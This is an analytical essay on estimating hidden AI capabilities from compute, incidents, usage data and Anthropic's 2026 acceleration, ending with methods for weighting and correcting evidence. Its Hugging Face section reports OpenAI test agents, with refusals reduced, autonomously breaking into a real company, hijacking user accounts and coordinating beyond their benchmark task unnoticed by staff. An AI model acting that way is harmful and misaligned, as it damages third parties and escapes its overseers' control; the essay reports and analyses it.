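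For the frontier models of 2026, outsiders know a good deal about the data centres but very little about the training runs. They can't observe which sites contributed to a run, how long it lasted, what number format the developer used, or what utilisation it achieved. Any figure they propose, such as the guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, belongs in Epoch AI's "speculative" grade.

How developers split compute between pretraining and post-training is also unclear. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, so Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year. It thought developers would then have to make their whole training runs larger again, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Without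 a reliable compute figure for the GPT-6 models, outsiders can't tell whether that prediction came true.

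## What incidents and everyday use reveal

Outsiders can learn about some of an AI system's behaviour without testing it or knowing how it was trained. For example, they may hear that it broke into a company's network, writes much of its developer's software or earns money from customers. This evidence comes from real conditions, so an analyst doesn't have to ask whether a benchmark resembles real work. But nobody designed it as a measurement, and very different systems can produce the same evidence.

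### Four explanations for one break-in

A successful break-in by an AI system has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Main explanation | What else the analyst would expect to find | What it implies about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | Few attempts, and use of flaws that nobody knew about | It can do more than its known rivals |
| More copies of a model, or a bigger budget | Many parallel attempts, most of them failures | Each copy may be no better than existing models |
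| Human help | Pauses for sleep, and choices that reflect outside knowledge | Much of the skill belongs to the people |
| A weak target | Known flaws and exposed passwords | Many weaker models could have done the same |

Suppose an analyst considers four explanations for a break-in and gives each a 25% chance: a stronger model, many copies, human help, or a weak target. The analyst thinks such a break-in had a 60% chance of happening with a stronger model, 40% with many copies, and 50% with either human help or a weak target. News of the break-in therefore raises the probability of a stronger model only from 25% to 30%. A log then shows nonstop activity at machine speed, which the analyst gives a 10% chance if people were steering and 80% otherwise. Human help drops to 4% and the stronger model rises to 38%, but many copies and a weak target together still account for 58%. These figures are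 invented, but the Hugging Face case of July 2026 went much the same way.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from many short-lived virtual computers, and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) gives a later count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

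The log strongly suggested automation but gave little evidence about which model was involved. Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model the attacker had used, and said it could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It was actually an unreleased model that its own developer was testing. An analyst who had split all the probability between the first two possibilities would have given this one a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule.

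OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them, with their refusals reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. On 26 August it published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR released its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Three investigators had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for the investigation, and one of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarized the results under the same title. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) covered the findings of an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller.

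| Published | Models named | Number of agents | Earliest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face | Unknown | A "swarm", no count | The days before |
| 21 July, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model" | No count | Not stated |
| 28 July, OpenAI | The second model is an internal prototype, never meant for release | No count | Not stated |
| 26 August, OpenAI | Mainly an internal research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol | A "collective" | 12 May, first message left for other agents |
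| 26 August, METR | Mainly the same internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 5% of the activity | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 in the attack | 7 July, start of the period examined |
| 16 September, Reuters | OpenAI's agents | No new count | 13 May, first known probing of Hugging Face |

#### Which model was responsible

OpenAI named the same two models throughout but changed how it described them. "Pre-release" suggested a product on its way to customers, so a forecaster might have expected more from OpenAI's next launch. A week later, OpenAI's description no longer supported that expectation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and had named first in its announcement, turned out to have played a small part.

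"Comparable in scale" and "even more capable" are compatible descriptions, but together they suggest that the difference in capability came from training. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. A trace reflects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. An equally skilled model that gave up sooner might never have reached Hugging Face.

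#### Human help

OpenAI's announcement also reduced, but did not remove, the uncertainty about how much people had helped. In The Korea Times, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the attack was almost entirely self-directed and showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and told the models to attempt complex attacks. Cools is right about responsibility, but for a capability estimate it matters more that no person seems to have chosen the target or guided the steps. The reduced refusals also matter, because customers had no access to that version.

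#### How many agents took part

The largest revision was to the number of agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described it as a change from "one or two agents" to about 700. Neither company had given a number in July, and Hugging Face had already described a swarm. Readers may have confused OpenAI's two models with two agents, but one model can run as many agents at once.

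OpenAI wrote in August that pooling their work took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. This effect can be large. If a job has three hard steps and an agent has a 5% chance of solving each, an agent working alone has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of completing all three. Among 700 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 8%. If they share every solved step, success is practically certain, although no agent has become more skilled.

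However, the 700 real agents weren't working independently. Greenblatt reports that one agent devised a way to get at Hugging Face's data and that hundreds of others were using it within hours. The count therefore overstates how many agents were needed to get in, though it is a fair guide to how much they did afterwards.

#### How hard the target was

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* leans towards the weak-target explanation. It attributes much of the attack's success to exposed credentials and holds that the attack used known techniques with new speed and autonomy. OpenAI, however, reported that the agents had also found previously unknown flaws. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest a capable system that used easier methods where they were available.

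METR's investigators couldn't settle this because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the security breach. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need full transcripts, staff interviews and permission to run the models again in similar situations. Rerunning a single agent with an ordinary amount of computation would show how much of the result came from the number of agents and the computation they used.

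ExploitGym scores would have given little warning of the incident. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before then, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. The agents broke into a real company while stuck on test questions but gained no points from it, so an outsider with only the scores would have seen failures.

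#### What the earlier date changes

Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence stressed that nothing pointed to a breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report had mentioned a stolen user credential, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further than that.

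The attribution is based on matching behaviour. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told Reuters that the activity fitted the agents' known conduct "to a tee". This would be weak evidence if others could have copied the conduct, but nobody had published a description of it before the May activity. Another developer's agents could still have behaved similarly while taking a similar test.

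Given the earlier date, the break-in looks more like the result of agents having repeated chances over two months than a sudden success, which lowers the estimate of how often one attempt succeeds. The earlier date doesn't show that the July model could have done the same in May, because OpenAI was training new research models during those weeks.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role in an incident at RubyGems, a software repository, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had discovered it. If a developer with full logs can miss its own agents' role in an incident, an outsider can infer very little from a lack of reported incidents.

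### Code, spending and revenue

Ordinary use leaves more traces than break-ins do, and they answer different questions.

| Trace | Peak capability | Reliability | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in | A lower bound | Very little, because failures usually stay out of sight | Little, unless the developer reveals the budget | Nothing |
| Share of code written by AI | Little, because routine code counts as much as hard code | Some, if people checked the code before accepting it | Nothing | Direct evidence |
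| Revenue | Little | Some, if customers keep paying | What customers pay, not what the developer spends | Direct evidence |
| Success rate on the developer's own tasks | Usually too low, because staff don't put every effort into each task | Direct evidence | Nothing without spending figures | Some |

The share of code that AI writes can overstate how much of people's earlier work it has taken over. If a team that used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand now writes 500, and its agents add 4,500, AI's share is 90%. But the team has handed over only half of its old work, and much of the new code may be experiments that nobody would have written before. OpenAI cautioned in September that the amount of code its research teams generate is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because its relation to research progress is uncertain.

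A company's internal spending on AI use can be evidence of a model that nobody outside has seen. OpenAI's chart shows that its median researcher's use stayed near $150 a day into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the rise began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This is plausible, but spending kept rising even though OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments after 7 August, which should have made it harder to use. OpenAI also values this use at its public list prices, so switching to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if researchers did the same amount of work.

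By October the median had reached $2,400 a day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled between March and October. Use can therefore grow much faster than ability, so a forecaster who treated growth in use as growth in ability would expect far too much of the system.

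Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because customers have to pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it his favourite "benchmark" for this reason. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Todd points out that the apparent acceleration in those figures could come from a shift in market share. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns 80 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 20 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* criticizes a forecast that Anthropic will earn $2 trillion in 2030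 for extending rapid early growth too far. Revenue is also a late signal of what a developer has, because an unreleased model earns nothing directly.

### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

Epoch AI asked in 2025 why models that could do hour-long benchmark tasks had automated so little, when most emails take less than an hour to write. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to estimate how long a task models can complete with 80% success. He gets nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. By his measure, the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

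OpenAI's November report gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which allow a rough check. The horizons below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
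| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure agrees with Naam's partly by luck, because the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data and because Naam had raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon would need more than a year and a half to double. Naam's claim of slow progress therefore seems to be mainly about reliability. Marcus similarly argues that 50% success is a low bar for benchmarks and that nobody has comparable data at 95% or 99%.

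The 33-fold gap also has several causes. It is the gap between 16 minutes and about nine hours, a figure converted from index scores. The last measured 80% horizon on Naam's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure makes the gap 15-fold, though OpenAI's October models were newer and probably better. Naam also accepts that an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's times. If experts were ten times as fast, the messiness of real work would have to explain a remaining gap of 1.5- to 3.3-fold. If their advantage were smaller, messiness would have to explain more.

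OpenAI's data can overstate what agents can do in some ways and understate it in others. According to Infobae, the company warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Its September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so those success rates overstate what agents did alone. But a busy researcher may give an agent one vague instruction and move on, whereas an evaluator measuring capability would improve the prompt and try again.

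An unreliable agent can still be very useful if its failures are easy to notice. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but the respondents knew how often the agents failed.

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, takes up Naam's argument and prefers market indicators to benchmark curves. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches the opposite view based on the scores of unreleased models, which he thinks show an acceleration that isn't visible in public models. Both positions can fit the same facts, because scores can rise quickly while models still fail too often to be left unsupervised.

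Naam's figures are also limited because one number for "real work" covers very different jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. An analyst estimating what work a hidden system could take over at a rival developer would do better to start from success rates for each kind of job than from a single task length.

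## A test case: Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026

Outsiders seldom learn how accurate their estimates of an unreleased system were, but Anthropic's 2026 models allow a partial check. Analysts spent months judging the company's pace of progress from published scores, and METR then studied the same question for 11 weeks with internal data. METR's answer is also an estimate, so the comparison mainly shows how much access to internal data changes the conclusion.

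### Claude Mythos Preview and the bend in the line

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it to the public, but it published the model's place on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which was well above that line.

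Anthropic gave two estimates of how much progress had sped up, depending on where the trend line bends. If it bends at Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The Forecasting AI Futures article with the 87-hour time horizon applied the higher factor to the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to get "over eight months of progress in two." The article also estimated the two models' scores from Anthropic's graph, at roughly 153 and 161. That 8-point gain would have taken only about six months on the old trend.

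The higher factor was fragile because the new slope depended largely on Mythos Preview alone. When a slope is measured over two months, a 2-point error in one model's score changes it by 12 points a year. The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but also calculated that if a roughly threefold speed-up lasted, time horizons would double every month and pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026.

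Other readers saw a one-time jump. According to leaks, Mythos was a new tier of model, larger than Opus, and Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining. The guess that it was trained with 10^27 FLOP roughly fits Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading models of that date, but that much compute could have been a big step for Anthropic. A larger model would explain a higher score without any change in the pace of research. Anthropic attributed the gains to human work, without giving details.

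Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored about 1 point above the old line, whereas Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, a lead of roughly five months. This seemed to support the one-time jump, but Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help much, so the result didn't rule out a lasting acceleration. Later models would be a better test, because over six months the old pace would add 7 or 8 points and a doubled pace about 15. Anthropic had those models by the autumn, but it had not released all of them.

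### What METR concluded from inside

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the evidence. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, along with records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal documents on what the models had contributed to research without help, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

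METR found that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This wider range is better to use because the 95% interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing.

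The estimate was fairly stable. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), Rodriguez describes how METR changed the statistical method, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models. Almost every version still gave around a twofold speed-up. These checks make it unlikely that one odd benchmark or model produced the result, but they all compare Anthropic with its own past.

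Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. Infobae also reports METR's warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the earlier rate had been 18, the speed-up would be only 1.6 times.

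These figures are very close to the lower of Anthropic's two fits from April, which gave 28.8 points a year and a factor of 1.86. The agreement is partly luck, because few models had appeared since the supposed bend, and METR's data include the same early scores. An outsider who had chosen that more cautious fit in April would still have had little to correct in November, while a forecast based on the factor of 4.28 would have been far too high.

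#### Why progress sped up

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by scaling its training compute faster than before. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the 0.9 difference between the new and old rates, AI use contributed about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2.

Some of the evidence for this is public. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Anthropic's researchers described large gains in their own areas. Rodriguez reports METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. The timing is weak evidence by itself, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a main factor. Another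 favoured an explanation that the public version replaces with "[redacted non-AI factor]".

### Why staff estimates count for little

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The figure had been half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier and about four for Mythos Preview in the spring.

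METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, two of METR's reasons are that people answered with little effort and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, coarse answer options and question framing. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The spring poll on Mythos Preview had 130 volunteers, who chose from fixed options after seeing an example of a 1.25-fold gain.

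Even accurate answers wouldn't show how fast the company was progressing, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain for researchers would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thought it would take roughly a 40-fold gain to double the pace. If each relationship follows a power law, a 12-fold gain makes progress 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's estimate and 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's.

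Code output is also hard to convert into research gains. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to infer researchers' productivity gains from a public statistic that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He accepts that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, and colleagues at METR disagree with his model. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time and each result still needs the same amount of code. Then even instant coding could only double the number of results, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean that researchers now use far more code for each result.

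### What the public models would have supported

An analyst who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have argued that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. thezvi doubted this account but calls it a valid claim until the internal models are added.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, tried several ways of drawing the trend through the scores on METR's graph. One version allowed both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope afterwards. Another delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train the next one with its help. The philosopher Toby Ord also allowed for a jump, on the grounds that Mythos came from a much larger training run. The table compares the results with Anthropic's and METR's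 estimates.

| Reading of the AECI scores | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Public models only, with a single step up at Mythos | No lasting change |
| Jump from a larger training run, then a new slope (Ord) | 1.4 times |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope after ten weeks (dprkay) | 1.69 times |
| Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
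| METR's estimate, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 times |

Allowing for a jump makes a large difference to the estimated rate of progress. At 29 points a year, Anthropic gained about 14 points more than it would have at the old rate. If 5.8 of the 29 points came from a one-time increase in model size, the remaining 23 points are 1.5 times the old rate.

dprkay accepts that a jump alone no longer fits the data once the newer models are included. But a jump combined with a moderate acceleration fits quite well, and it explains why Mythos Preview was so much better than the Opus model released days later. dprkay guesses that the pace has recently reached about twice the old rate but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. This seems reasonable, though the fits are rough. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 make the graphs and acknowledges that the differences might be noise.

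On this index, the unreleased models were less far ahead than rumours suggested. Two of them have the same dates on the graph as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The newest internal model scored higher, but the two smaller leads don't fit well with the accounts Mills collected of models "far more powerful" than anything released. For outsiders, the unreleased scores were useful mainly because they extended the trend by several months and made a one-time jump less plausible.

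An attentive outsider also had more evidence than the public models. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The later figure of 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so adding the newest models changed the best estimate by less than its margin of error. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 isn't good evidence that the acceleration was increasing.

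### Relying on evidence that Anthropic redacted

The test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Rodriguez cites in reply to Ord, argues that they are the part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR said that they did.

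According to Rodriguez, METR took the twofold estimate more seriously because of the redacted evidence. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, so they have to treat the conclusion as an expert judgement.

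It is still fairly strong evidence. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own prediction. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though NDTV notes that AI companies provide it with model access and tokens. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. His agreement adds some support because he has seen the data, but he also speaks for the company under review.

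Many commentators changed their forecasts after the report, including some who had expected a much smaller speed-up. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they had all read the same public version. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did a more independent check. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli used public data to examine whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals, and that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

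### "Less than a factor of 2"

The speed-up also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets one of the policy's thresholds if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI. By the time it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

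Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized Anthropic's position as being that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Rodriguez quotes Anthropic as saying publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

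The public statement was correct about that number but left out how close it was to the threshold. A reader might have guessed anything from 1.2 to 1.9. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was similar to METR's later interval, the true speed-up was about as likely to be above 2 as below it. When a developer reports only that a measurement is under a limit, an analyst should treat values just under the limit as possible and ask for the estimate and its error.

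METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had been more critical of the February risk report, saying that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

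In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

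A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. An analyst would be misreading the new filing to take it as a sign that Anthropic's current models had suddenly improved.

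The stock market listing gave Anthropic mixed incentives. Rapid progress may attract investors, but crossing the threshold brings demanding commitments, and a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus. McCandlish promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### Applying the case to other developers

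Outsiders came close to METR's figure largely because Anthropic had published an index of its models and estimates of its own acceleration. An analyst studying a company that publishes neither would have to rely on public releases, which in this case were compatible with no lasting acceleration. A state programme might not have public releases either.

METR assessed only Anthropic, so its estimate may not apply to OpenAI or Google. If part of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up, a developer that was already ahead would have less to gain that way. The three-week lead of unreleased models over public ones may also differ at other companies, because it depends on how long each company waits to release its models.

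The case also tests estimates of pace better than estimates of what any one model can do. METR's figure comes mostly from tasks that a program can score, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Such measurements could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

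## Combining evidence and correcting an early reading

METR struggled to combine its evidence about Anthropic, and most outside analysts have the same difficulty with less evidence. Their readings disagree, some come from the same source, and evaluators sometimes announce that a published figure was wrong.

### Weighting readings by their precision

A reading's *precision* is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. To combine several readings of one quantity, an analyst multiplies each by its precision, adds the results and divides by the total precision. A reading with half the standard deviation of another therefore counts four times as much. The combined estimate's precision is the sum of the separate precisions.

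It is better to combine time-horizon estimates in doublings than in hours, because an estimate is about as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview gave a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In doublings, that interval has a midpoint of about 22 hours and a standard deviation of 0.69. The forecast based on the model's index score gave 87 hours with no stated error. If we assume its standard deviation was 1.5 doublings, the precisions are 2.1 for the test and 0.44 for the forecast, so the test gets 83% of the weight and the combined estimate is about 28 hours.

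This calculation assumes the two errors are independent, which isn't quite true. The forecast started from METR's own 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6, so a flaw in METR's tasks or human times would affect both readings. The 28-hour estimate is therefore less certain than the formula indicates.

Averaging is also a mistake when readings differ by much more than their margins of error can explain. METR's lowest and highest time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11 and 270 hours, came from different treatments of the same runs. A weighted average would only hide the choice between those treatments.

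### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 1 to 4 that a hidden system has some capability. A news site publishes a leak with a likelihood ratio of 4, which by Bayes' rule raises the probability from 20% to 50%. Then a second site rewrites the first site's story. It would have done so whether or not the leak was true, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. If the forecaster treated the report as independent evidence and multiplied by 4 again, the odds would become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

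A second report often adds a little evidence. The forecaster should ask how likely it was, given that the first had already appeared. Perhaps the second site called its own source, and would have run the story 90% of the time if the leak was true and 60% if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

Numerical readings can overlap in the same way. If n readings have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent readings. Ten forecasts that all extend METR's graph might have errors that correlate at 0.5. They would then be worth about 1.8 independent forecasts, and a thousand would be worth less than 2.

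### A corrected reading replaces the old one

A correction is an extreme case of overlap, because the old and new figures describe the same measurement. The corrected reading should replace the old one in the calculation rather than count as additional evidence.

Suppose that before any test, an analyst's estimate of a system's time horizon (the prior estimate) is 4 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. A first test gives 16 hours with the same standard deviation. The two have equal weight, so the combined estimate is 8 hours, halfway between them in doublings. The testers then find a mistake and correct their reading from 16 hours to 8. The table counts doublings from 1 hour, so 4 hours is 2 doublings and 16 hours is 4.

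| What the analyst does | Calculation | Estimate | Standard deviation in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first reading, before the correction | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | 8 hours | 0.71 |
| Replaces it with the corrected reading | (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 | 5.7 hours | 0.71 |
| Adds the correction as new evidence | (2 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3 | 8 hours | 0.58 |
| Moves halfway from the old estimate to the right one | (3 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.75 | 6.7 hours | No clear value |

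The right answer is the corrected reading, 5.7 hours. The first reading was the true horizon plus some ordinary measurement error and a mistake. The corrected reading has the same ordinary error without the mistake, so the first reading provides no further information about the true horizon.

An analyst who adds the correction as new evidence stays at 8 hours and becomes more confident, because the new reading seems to confirm the estimate. The analyst puts the chance that the horizon is above 8 hours at 50%, when the evidence supports only 24%. People often move only halfway to the corrected estimate, which may feel sensible, but that estimate is already cautious because combining the reading with the prior gives the reading only half the weight.

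The same rule has a shorter form, which also works when other readings have arrived in the meantime:

change in the estimate = the reading's share of the total precision × change in the reading

In the example, the reading had half the total precision and fell by one doubling, so the estimate falls by half a doubling. If two more tests of the same quality had followed, the first reading would have a quarter of the total precision, and the estimate would fall by only a quarter of a doubling. With odds, the analyst divides by the old likelihood ratio and multiplies by the new one. If the leak's ratio turns out to be 1.5 instead of 4, the probability falls from 50% to 27%. To make these corrections, the analyst needs a record of the prior and of each reading's weight, which can't be reconstructed from the latest estimate alone.

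Corrections can also change a reading's error. If the testers had also halved the error to half a doubling, the corrected reading would have four times the precision of the prior, and the estimate would be 7 hours. Although the reading fell by half, the estimate would fall only slightly because the corrected reading would get more weight.

### Different reasons for a revision

The replacement rule is simplest to apply when a published figure changes because someone fixed a mistake. Figures also change because the evaluator adopted a new method or the system improved.

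| What changed | What to do with the old reading | What to do with the new reading |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator fixed a measurement error | Discard it | Put it in the old one's place, with the old date |
| The evaluator adopted a new method | Keep it only for comparison with other readings by the old method | Compare it only with readings by the new method |
| The system itself changed | Keep it as a reading of the earlier version | Add it as a reading of the later version |

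If an analyst mistakes a new method for a change in the system, an unchanged model will seem to have improved. Mistaking a real improvement for a correction to an earlier estimate makes the earlier version look stronger than it was and progress look slower than it was.

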